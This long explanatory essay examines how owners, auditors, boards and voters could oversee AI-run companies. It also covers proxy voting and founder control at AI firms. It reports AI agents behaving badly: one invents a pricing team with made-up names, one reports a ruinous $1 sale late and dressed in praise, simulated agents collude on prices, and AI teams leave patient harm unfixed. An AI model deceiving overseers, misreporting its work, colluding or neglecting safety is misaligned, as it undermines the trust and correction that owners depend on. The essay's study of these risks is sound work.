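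Some of the records that explain a decision may also be held outside the company. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing on a law journal's blog, points out that one AI agent often splits a task among specialised agents built by other companies, while the liability rules that lawmakers are drafting assume a single agent. If the ferry company's agent asked another firm's agent to find a fuel supplier, only the other firm might have a record of the reason for the choice.

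Turning a log into accounts takes judgement. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI system called Mona. Within weeks the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, concluded that Mona was driving the café out of business. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) gave the same figures but added that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. Mona had also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a few staff. Someone has to decide whether to count the gloves as stock or write them off as waste, and in an AI-run firm the system that bought them might make that decision.

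Auditors usually test a sample of transactions. If 1% of a company's transactions are false and an auditor checks 60 at random, she has a 45% chance of finding at least one false one. That chance is almost the same whether the company made a million transactions or a billion, so volume alone doesn't make sampling ineffective. She may have more trouble finding reliable evidence to check the transactions against. Today she can ask a supplier to confirm an invoice, or look for a delivery note signed by a dock worker. If AI systems wrote the invoice, the delivery note and the confirmation, all three could agree and still be wrong.

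Regulators have begun to address parts of this problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed US companies, has tightened its rules for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from outside, the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must test either the information or the controls over it. Auditors of companies without human bookkeepers would have to follow this rule too, although it was not designed for such companies. Britain's Financial Reporting Council issued guidance on using AI in audits in June 2025. It also reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that they did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality.

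The board sees much less of an AI-run firm than the auditor does. Board papers can describe only a few of the firm's decisions, so whoever chooses which ones to include largely decides what the directors discuss.

Shareholders see even less. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 US companies. The share of companies that listed AI among their risks rose from 4% in the 2020 filings to 43% in the 2024 filings. But the 2024 filings contained an average of only 2.7 different sentences about AI risk per company, and many of the warnings were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk. About a quarter of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. If a ferry company warns that AI "may produce inaccurate results", an investor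 can't tell from that whether an AI system decides when the ships sail.

### What the law asks of directors

Delaware's courts have required directors to monitor their companies since the 1996 *Caremark* case, which arose after a health-care company paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The state's Supreme Court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and most claims fail.

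Shareholders who sue directors for poor oversight have a better chance when the board ignored a danger at the centre of the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after three people died in a listeria outbreak. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, and warnings that reached management did not reach the directors. In 2021, a judge let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes. In 2022, a court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, over a huge cyberattack, because poor oversight of a business risk did not amount to bad faith. In July 2025, Meta's current and former directors settled a claim about users' privacy the day after the trial began.

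A ferry company's directors could probably satisfy their duty of oversight without understanding the company's AI system. They would need a safety committee, regular reports and a serious response to any warning they received. If the reports were false and nothing made the directors suspicious, shareholders would struggle to prove bad faith. The duty would also give shareholders little protection against an AI system that wasted money legally.

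Replacing managers with AI might also make it harder for shareholders to hold someone liable for hiding problems. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, mostly within their own departments. A human safety chief who hid a warning could therefore face a lawsuit. If an AI system did her job, shareholders could sue only the people around it, who might never have seen the warning.

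Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can ask to inspect a company's records before they sue. In March 2025, Delaware narrowed this right largely to formal documents, such as minutes and the papers the board received, though courts can order more in limited circumstances. So even if an AI-run company logged everything, an investor would usually see only the board's summary of the log.

### What happened when AI systems ran shops

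In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an AI shopkeeper called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first trial, which lasted about a month and used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking costs and customers, and added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Cash seemed to have imposed some discipline, since discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each cost the shop the full price of a sale. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight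 times as many. A board that looked only at discounts would have concluded that Cash was doing well, but Anthropic thought the shop might have started making money in spite of Cash.

The overseers could see the refunds because they had every record and the business was small. They also had time to act, because Claudius couldn't make payments and had to ask a person before each purchase. Requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more than adding a chief executive.

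Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the limits of this oversight. By then the company had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related firms, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. Its staff could read almost every conversation with customers, but not all of the agents' reasoning, tool use or messages to one another. They had other AI systems look for obvious misconduct in real time. To save money, they gave these systems only short stretches of text, which often weren't enough to determine whether an agent's statement was true. Another AI system periodically reread the records in much longer pieces.

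One agent, asked who made sure prices were fair, said it had a pricing team of four people, at least two of whom reviewed every price change in a process that was "documented and audited regularly". When asked for names, the agent gave four, but none of these people existed. The answer alone would have reassured a reader, but the agent's written reasoning showed it inventing the names. Another agent set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

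A third agent held a sale in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It alerted Andon Labs only after somebody asked whether the sale was affordable, reporting orders that would cost about $493,000 to fill against $40 in revenue. The same message listed the customers' high loyalty ratings and called the $1,000 a major injection of cash. The message included all the figures a director would need, but it came late and mixed them with praise for the sale.

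Simulations allow longer trials. In *Vending-Bench 2*, another Andon Labs test, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the main score is an average over five such years. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported a version in which three models ran competing machines, could email one another, and began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Agreeing on minimum prices with competitors is illegal in the United States, but a shareholder who saw only the final balances would have had no reason to suspect that the models had done so.

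Andon Labs also moved on to full-sized shops. For Andon Market in San Francisco, it signed a three-year lease and gave an AI manager called Luna $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. The shop had not made a profit by August 2026. That month, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. For months it only gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training. Staff at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider the employee. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

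The human staff at an AI-run café in Stockholm exposed the AI's mistakes in a way no log would have. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of the AI, Mona, ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". An owner could have learned more from visiting the café than from reading its accounts, where an order for tomatoes looks normal. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the cost of running the AI often equalled or exceeded the day's revenue.

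These were tiny businesses, many of the office customers were trying to fool the AI, and several of the models are now old. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that after six months the vending machine at Anthropic ran so well that it had become "a bit boring". He doubted that people could do much better, but said the AI performed worse in more complicated businesses. Better models will probably make fewer obvious mistakes, such as ordering useless tomatoes, which would help owners but also give overseers fewer reasons to look more closely.

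### When each agent leaves a problem to the others

A large company would need many AI agents, and a team of them can behave worse than its members would alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) documented this in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then looked for the cause.

In one experiment, AI agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them would bring the average cost to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose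 between meeting the cost limit and saving patients.

In one experiment, AI agents wrote programs to detect sepsis. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others an agent acting as project manager divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and no more than 5 with the remaining two. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. An owner therefore can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or from how one agent behaves alone.

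Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it harmed patients. When they did discover the harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but the link was weaker for the news recommender. The 84% figure relies on another AI model's classification of behaviour in the transcripts, and it may not apply to other systems because every team used Anthropic's models.

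At a ferry company, the agent that plans the timetable might notice that a ship's safety inspection is overdue but leave it to the maintenance agent. The maintenance agent might assume that nobody would schedule the ship until it had passed. Both logs would show an agent doing its assigned job. People also leave problems to one another. Slaw's *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2026) describes organisations that answer questions about AI risk by pointing to a committee, the IT department or the good sense of their staff, so that nobody is clearly responsible for the risk.

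Having agents review one another's work often failed to solve the problem, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager didn't solve it either. The best results came from having the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program. A ferry board could demand the same arrangement and have the safety agent report to the board's own safety committee. The board would still need a way to tell whether that agent was doing its job.

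### Could AI make companies easier to understand?

There is a good case that AI-run companies will be easier to oversee than human-run ones. An AI system can keep a record of every message, calculation and instruction, whereas human managers may settle things by phone and forget their reasons. Luna's conversation logs, for example, show that it recommended dismissing the employee who had been late only after people intervened. A board can also rerun an AI's decision, which it can't do with a human executive's. If it suspects that the ferry company's AI improperly favoured a fuel supplier, it can run the same system on the same bids with the names removed and see whether the choice changes.

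AI auditors could then examine every transaction instead of a sample of 60, and they might be cheap enough for small owners. Suppose an AI audit has a 10% chance of finding a problem whose correction would add $1 million to the ferry company's value. A shareholder with 1% can expect to gain $1,000. She would lose money on an audit that cost $2,000 but make money on one that cost $500. A pension fund with 5% would pay for either. The audit is worth the money only if the owners can get the problem corrected, which may depend on votes that other AI tools cast.

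Owners would also need access to the logs. They have no general right to it, and a company has some good reasons to refuse, since competitors can buy shares too. The board's audit committee could instead hire the AI auditor, give it access, and publish the auditor's conclusions. This would help the owners only if they trusted the committee.

AI auditors may not be good enough yet. Tax work is a rough guide to their ability, because it also involves applying detailed rules to messy records. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests AI agents on tax tasks and counts an attempt as a pass if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. The 95% threshold is demanding, and an AI auditor can be useful without meeting it, because a person can investigate whatever it flags. AI has been improving quickly, so the score may soon be out of date.

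However well auditors understand an AI-run ferry company's logs, they can't tell from the logs alone whether a fuel delivery arrived. Auditors have long visited warehouses to count stock, and they would have more reason to do so at an AI-run company. They could measure the fuel in the tanks, check the company's bank balances against the bank's own records, and ask passengers whether the ferries sailed. These checks would become less reliable if AI systems also ran the bank and the tank sensors.

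### Is an auditor built on the same model independent?

Rules on auditors' independence mainly concern money and relationships. An auditor can't own shares in a client, for example, or audit her own bookkeeping. If one copy of an AI model keeps a company's books and another copy audits them, the two might have no financial connection and still make the same mistakes.

Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, which Anthropic thought explained why they shared so many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to agree. The second approval did not catch that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and another employee had to point this out to them.

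Adding copies of the same AI auditor helps less than adding independent auditors. Suppose an AI auditor misses 10% of serious errors. If a second auditor's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, only 1% of errors get past both. But if half of the errors the first auditor misses are ones that every copy of the model would miss, a second copy still leaves more than 5% undetected, and adding more copies can't bring the figure below 5%. The real result would probably be worse, because a manager running on the same model would be especially likely to make the errors its auditor misses.

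A separate copy of the same model still catches some mistakes. Luna found its forgotten attendance policy as soon as somebody told it where to look, so the model could notice the problem. An auditor copy with its own instructions and access to the bank's records could correct many such lapses of memory or attention. It would be much less likely to catch a mistake that comes from the training they share.

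An auditor model from a different developer should share fewer of the manager's blind spots. It would probably still share some, because developers train their models on much of the same text. It would also protect owners against a conflict of loyalties. If one developer supplies both the ferry company's manager and its auditor, the developer's instructions may shape both what the manager does and what the auditor reports. The board could reduce this risk by having its audit committee choose and pay for an auditor from a different developer, and by keeping some human auditors to inspect the ships.

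## Who casts shareholders' votes

Understanding an AI-run firm gives its owners power over it only if they can act on what they learn. Voting is their most direct way to act, but at large companies, fund managers cast many of the votes on other people's behalf.

### From a saver to the meeting

If a saver puts $10,000 into an index fund and the ferry company makes up 0.01% of the index, one dollar of her savings is in the ferry company. If she saves through a pension plan, someone else chooses the fund for her. The fund legally owns the shares, so it has the vote, and a stewardship team at the fund's manager decides how to use it. Voting through representatives like these is called proxy voting. The team may buy research from a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how to vote on company ballots and often handles the paperwork. The best known are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and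 Glass Lewis.

Brian Daly, a division director at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the history of this arrangement in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a speech of January 2026. In 1988 the Labor Department treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to savers, and the SEC took up the idea in a 2003 rule. Fund managers came to believe that they had to vote on everything, and many made a proxy adviser's recommendation their default. They can override it, but Daly pointed out that overriding any default takes a lot of effort.

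The three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have their own voting policies. According to *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026), "a dozen or so" professionals at these firms vote millions of savers' shares in America's largest companies by applying general policies to tens of thousands of ballots. Vanguard split its stewardship staff into two teams in 2026, but Cooley's *Vanguard's Updated Voting Policies* found no substantive differences between the teams' policies for US companies.

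### More votes than shares

Many shareholders don't vote, which gives extra weight to those who do. If a group of managers always votes, then

share of votes cast = share of stock held ÷ turnout

If turnout is 80%, managers with 25% of the ferry company's shares have about 31% of the votes cast. A challenger for a board seat then needs the votes of just over 40% of all shares to win. If the managers oppose her, those votes must come from the 55% of shares that other people vote, so she needs nearly three-quarters of that group.

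*Big Three Power, and Why It Matters* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2022) reports that at the end of 2021 the big three held a median of 21.9% of the shares in companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and cast 24.9% of the votes. Other estimates of their holdings are lower. Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* gives roughly 20% of the US stock market, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026) gives 15–16% of the S&P 500. The forum's article also reports that about 71% of individual shareholders and 9% of institutions don't vote. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) projected that the three could cast as much as 40% of S&P 500 votes within two decades.

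### Why the managers may not use their votes well

Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index managers have little reason to spend money watching companies, because their investors receive nearly all the benefit. Suppose the ferry company is worth $1 billion and one manager's funds own 10% of it. The manager spends $50,000 investigating the company's AI system and gets a fault corrected, which raises the company's value by 2%. The funds' investors gain $2 million, but if the manager charges them 0.05% of their assets a year, its income rises by only $1,000 a year.

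They also think index managers defer too much to company executives, partly because executives can take their business elsewhere and companies might campaign for laws against managers who use their power too openly. The voting record is consistent with this. In 2025, according to Semafor, Vanguard backed only 8.6% of the candidates who challenged a company's own nominees, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%, though the challengers may have been worse candidates. The Harvard forum's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026) reports that the ten largest US fund managers supported management more than the next 40 did. Average support for management's resolutions was 95.6%, but this is weak evidence of deference because many of those resolutions are routine.

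Several legal scholars, including Marcel Kahan, Edward Rock and Jeffrey Gordon, view index managers' stewardship more favourably. Defenders argue that good stewardship attracts new customers, and that managers who hold shares in almost every listed company have more at stake than a calculation for one company suggests. Bebchuk and Hirst doubt that either incentive is strong enough.

The defenders' point about breadth has some force for general rules. If a manager with $10 trillion in its funds adopted a policy that raised the value of every holding by 0.1%, the same 0.05% fee would bring in another $5 million a year, which could pay for careful study of the policy. So index managers might well adopt a rule against re-electing any board that lets one executive rewrite the AI's instructions. They would have much less reason to check whether the ferry company's board was telling the truth about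 who could rewrite them.

### Twelve people

In *The Problem of Twelve* (2018), the law professor John Coates predicted that "a dozen or fewer people" would soon control most public companies. Bebchuk and Hirst note that he feared big fund managers would use their power too much, while they themselves fear that managers will use it too little.

These people can't order the ferries to stop sailing, but they could decide who sits on the board. Suppose a challenger and a sitting director compete for one seat, and index funds hold 25% of the shares. Of the other shares, 30% of the total are voted for the challenger, 25% are voted for the director, and 20% aren't voted. The result depends on which rule the index funds follow.

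| Index funds' rule | Challenger | Sitting director |
|---|---|---|
| Vote with the board | 30% | 50% |
| Follow a proxy adviser who prefers the challenger | 55% | 25% |
| Copy the proportions of the other votes | 43.6% | 36.4% |
| Abstain | 30% | 25% |

The third rule is mirror voting, which bills before Congress would require the largest index managers to use for shares whose underlying investors give no instructions. Hu and colleagues recalculated past votes and estimate that mirroring would have changed less than 0.5% of the outcomes, so the index managers rarely determined the result. This is a good reply to the claim that a dozen people already control companies, but it doesn't settle the matter, because most ballots are uncontested, executives may drop a plan they expect the big managers to oppose, and a few close elections can decide who controls a company.

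Hu and colleagues also found that results would have changed significantly, especially on contentious items, if index funds had always copied management or a proxy adviser. The funds must therefore have used some judgement of their own. The study's estimates assume that everyone else would have voted the same way under the new rule. Lund and Talley (2026) question this assumption in *House of Mirrors*, because mirroring can change other shareholders' strategies. A hedge fund with 20% of the ferry company casts 25% of the votes when turnout is 80%. If the index funds mirror or abstain, its share is effectively 36%, which makes buying such a stake more attractive. A founder with 20% would gain just as much, even without shares that carry extra votes.

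Having so few voters could also help the owners of AI-run firms. A dozen stewards could publish a policy next spring demanding that a company's AI obey its elected board, which millions of savers couldn't easily agree to do. But savers would then depend on people they didn't choose, who bear little of the loss if they make a mistake.

### Government pressure on voting and advice

The US government has been encouraging fund managers to vote less and to rely less on proxy advisers. An executive order in December 2025 directed the SEC to consider whether proxy advisers should register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. It also directed the SEC to consider when managers who use the same proxy adviser count as a group acting together under securities law. The same question could arise for managers who all use the same AI model to decide their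 votes.

In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter stating that it had no current intention of challenging ISS's business. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026), the department cited concentration among proxy advisers but did not accuse ISS of breaking the law. A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating how the big three vote.

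The SEC went further in December 2026, when its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirmed that a manager and an index fund may agree that the manager will not vote, will only abstain, or will vote only on certain matters, such as mergers. If many index funds stopped taking part, some companies couldn't hold valid meetings because too few shares would be present. The guidance cites Hu and colleagues' estimate that this would affect about 3% of meetings. Funds could avoid the problem by abstaining, since shares that abstain count as present.

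Officials justify these changes partly by cost. In July 2026, Daly complained that managers were "spending investor money" on unnecessary voting, according to Debevoise's *Director Daly's Remarks Highlight Division of Investment Management Priorities* (2026). He has a point for investors who want only the index's return, but votes also protect that return. If all passive investors give up voting to save money, an AI-run firm's management has fewer people to satisfy.

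Daly has also said there is nothing inherently wrong with using a proxy adviser. A small fund that owns shares in 3,000 companies can't study 3,000 ballots itself, so it needs someone else to read them.

### Letting savers choose

Fund managers can instead pass the choice to investors. Vanguard's Investor Choice programme covers 32 funds. An investor picks one voting policy, and Vanguard applies it to her portion of the fund's shares in every company. According to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026), the programme had 507,000 participants with $151.3 billion by July 2026, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. Across the industry, more than 900 funds now offer some form of choice, up from about 400 the year before.

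Even after this growth, few people take part. Vanguard's *Investor Choice* reports that nearly 22 million investors, with nearly $4 trillion, are eligible, so about 2.3% of them have signed up, and they hold less than 4% of the money. At BlackRock, institutions with about a quarter of the eligible assets have enrolled, but fewer than 5% of invited individual accounts have. In a survey for Vanguard, 85% of investors said it was important for managers to consider their preferences. Most evidently don't think signing up is worth the effort, which is sensible because one saver's choice will almost never change a result.

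Choosing a voting policy doesn't necessarily move power away from management. By value, 38% of the selections at Vanguard were for a policy aligned with company boards and 28% were for the funds' own policy. ExxonMobil lets small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares with the board. If a firm's directors accept whatever its AI chief executive recommends, such an instruction in effect gives the AI the shareholder's vote.

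### AI starts to fill in the ballots

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm replaced its outside proxy advisers for US companies with an in-house AI tool called Proxy IQ. It told clients in a memo quoted by Banking Dive that it was the first major investment firm to do this and that the tool would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. Accounts differ on how much the tool decides. Banking Dive reports that it will help make voting decisions, while Fortune (2026) describes JPMorgan as relying "solely" on it, and Paul Weiss' *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties with ISS and Glass Lewis* refers to AI tools that conduct the research and make the decisions. The AI has replaced a research supplier if employees examine every contested vote, but if they mostly accept its answer, it has become the new default, with the same influence that Daly described.

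The proxy adviser Glass Lewis announced a merger with Clarity AI in September 2026. *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* (Dina, 2026) describes the merger as combining voting research with sustainability data and AI. Glass Lewis' *Policy Guidelines* page advertises platforms that let fund investors choose how to vote, and policies written for individual clients. Two clients with different policies may still depend on the same research, so an error in it could mislead both.

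AI could also vote for small investors directly. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), Fulay, Demir and colleagues propose that each saver have an AI representative that learns her views from questionnaires, interviews and corrections. For each proposal, the representative estimates the probability that she would support it. The fund then weights the estimates by how much each saver has invested:

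estimated support = Σ vᵢ πᵢ

where vᵢ is saver i's share of the fund's money and πᵢ is the probability that she would vote yes. Suppose three savers own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund and their probabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. Estimated support is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.08, or 59%. If the fund instead rounds each saver to a yes or a no, support is 50%. It also has to decide whether to divide its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority, so whoever designs the system can affect a close result without touching anybody's opinions.

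The representative might eventually vote as the saver would if she had time to study the proposal. This could improve her vote, but it would also be harder for her to tell when the representative was wrong. If it backs a merger she dislikes, it can say that she would have liked the merger had she read the documents. Fulay and colleagues want savers to receive the reasons for each vote and to be able to correct their representative. They acknowledge that people might stop paying attention, the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe for society in general. But so few small investors vote now that even an imperfect representative could increase their influence.

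### When AI writes both sides of the argument

Suppose a shareholder wants the ferry company to pay out half its profits. Her AI drafts the proposal, the company's AI writes the board's reply, a proxy adviser's AI compares the two, and savers' AI representatives cast the votes. The debate might be better than today's, because thousands of systems could check the figures in the board's reply against the published accounts, which few human voters would do.

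A company can test its wording on an AI voter in a way it can't with a person. It could run a copy of a widely used model and try different versions of its reply until it found the one that won the most votes. Suppose, for illustration, that wording alone shifts support for the board with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of 100 versions would do about five points better than an average one. The shareholder's AI could test wording too, but the company knows more about its own business and can choose which true facts to leave out.

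Voters could protect themselves by using models from different developers and having them start from the company's accounts instead of the board's statement. Somebody also has to be responsible for checking, because each system might otherwise leave it to another, as the agents did in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment.

### Millions of opinions or a few models

AI representatives would give small owners much more weight if the representatives voted faithfully. Suppose individuals own 30% of the ferry company and institutions own 70%, and 71% of individuals' shares and 9% of institutions' shares go unvoted. Individuals then cast 12% of the votes. If AI representatives voted all of the individuals' shares, that figure would rise to 32%, more than the big three cast at a typical large company now.

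Whether the owners held that power would depend on the kind of mistakes their representatives made. Suppose 60% of individual owners, weighted by shares, want to replace the board. If each representative has a 10% chance of misreading its owner in either direction, 58% of individual owners' votes still go against the board. Now suppose nearly all the representatives run on one model, which favours sitting directors whenever an owner's wishes are unclear. If it misreads a third of the owners who want change and nobody else, only 40% of the votes go against the board. The developer's training has then decided the result, even though millions of people voted. The conflict of interest would be worse if the same developer also supplied the ferry company's AI chief executive.

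There is little direct evidence on which of these is more likely. Earlier studies reviewed by Fulay and colleagues found that language models can predict people's votes on new policy statements from their previous votes. Models tend to predict majority groups' opinions better than minorities', though detailed interviews reduce this gap. Fulay and colleagues recommend testing AI representatives on real shareholder proposals but report no such test.

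*Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) studies a setting closer to corporate voting, organisations whose members vote with blockchain tokens. It used several language models to detect whether a proposal's text nudged readers towards a particular vote. ChatGPT found no nudge in 53.3% of proposals and Llama 3.3 found none in 72.5%. Llama 3.3 read a different selection of proposals, which may explain part of the gap. The models were also only classifying text, so two models that disagree about a proposal's wording might still vote the same way on it.

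A more useful experiment would give several models the same real ballots, along with the stated views of many investors. If the votes varied mainly with the investor, the models would be representing investors as intended. If they varied mainly with the model, or hardly varied, the models' developers would have more influence over the votes than the investors. Fund managers could run this experiment on past ballots before letting any AI vote.

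Few people have taken up voting choice, which suggests that most would accept whichever representative their fund or broker gave them and never correct it. A few models would then be more likely to vote alike, unless funds offered models from several developers and asked savers a few questions before the first vote, so that the models had some preferences to represent.

Small owners also need something to vote on. Shareholders submitted 789 proposals to US companies in 2026, down from 951 the year before, although Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports that average support rose to 27.9%. In September the SEC proposed repealing the federal rule that makes companies put eligible shareholders' proposals on their ballots. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave the matter to state law and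 each company's governing documents. An AI could draft a proposal for almost nothing, such as one asking the ferry company to disclose whose orders its systems follow. But if the rule is repealed, a company might be able to keep the proposal off the ballot unless its governing documents require it to be included, and shareholders who wanted an answer would then have to try to replace the directors.

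## Whether founders and special committees can outvote or bypass other owners

Shareholders need a majority of the votes to replace a board, and at several of the leading AI companies a few founders already hold that majority. Most of those founders own a small part of their company. They get their majority from dual-class shares.

### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose insiders own a fraction a of all the shares, each of their shares carries k votes, and everyone else's carry one. The insiders' share of the votes is

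ka ÷ (ka + 1 − a)

This is more than half when ka is greater than 1 − a, or

a > 1 ÷ (k + 1)

If insiders' shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, insiders need about 9.1% of the company for a majority of the votes. With twenty votes per share, they need about 4.8%. If the ferry company's founder owns 100,000 of its one million shares and each of hers carries ten votes, she has a million votes and everyone else has 900,000. She can choose the whole board even if every other shareholder opposes her. If only 80% of the other shares vote, she needs only about 7.4% of the company to do this.

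In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13.5% of Meta, but his shares carried ten votes each, which gave him about 61% of the votes. Proposals to give every share one vote fail year after year because he votes against them.

A founder's majority shrinks when the company sells new shares to raise money. If the ferry company issues 200,000 ordinary shares to pay for ships, its founder's stake falls to 8.3% and her votes to 47.6%. AI companies need far more money, so their founders have a strong reason to avoid losing votes this way. In 2014, Google created shares with no votes, which let it pay staff and buy companies without weakening its founders' control.

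Anthropic's seven co-founders have stronger protection. When the company filed to go public in October 2026, they owned about 240 million shares each, which together made up a little under a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of those shares, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company. They would then need about 50 votes per share to keep a majority. Instead, the company created a single Class F share, which belongs to a separate company owned by the founders. It has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, however many other shares exist. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan. People who bought shares in the IPO had no say in the plan but could read its terms before buying.

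### Sunsets, exemptions and moving to another state

Some companies limit founder control with a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a fixed number of years or an event such as the founder's death or departure. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, recommends a limit of seven years. Anthropic's Class F share has no fixed time limit. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

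A clause that takes effect when a founder leaves works because founders eventually get tired of running a company. If an AI system ran the company, a founder could stay in office for decades with little effort, though a clause with a fixed date would still take effect.

Stock exchanges also relax their rules for companies that one person or group controls. Nasdaq normally requires that most directors be independent and that independent directors set executives' pay and oversee board nominations. It waives these rules when one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, although the audit committee must still be independent. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under these rules, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The exemption is optional, but outside shareholders at a controlled company can't outvote a decision to use it.

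Founders with enough votes can also change which state's law governs the company. In 2023 Greg Maffei, who controlled most of the votes at the travel company TripAdvisor, used them to approve a move from Delaware to Nevada, where it is harder for shareholders to sue directors. Most of the other votes were against the move. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in February 2025 that the courts should treat it as an ordinary business decision. A month later Delaware passed a law that made it easier for companies to defend deals with their controlling shareholders and narrowed shareholders' right to inspect records.

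### Who appoints the directors of AI companies

Founders control the board through their votes at three of the five companies below. Anthropic and OpenAI have given much of that power to bodies with a duty to the public.

| Company | Who can elect and remove directors | Position of other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' Class F share decides the other three | The public's shares carry votes but can't win a contest against the founders; Amazon's and Google's carry no general vote |
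| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all of them | Investors share in the company's value but can't remove its directors |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes in 2025 | One vote per Class A share and none per Class C share |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes in 2025 | One vote per Class A share |
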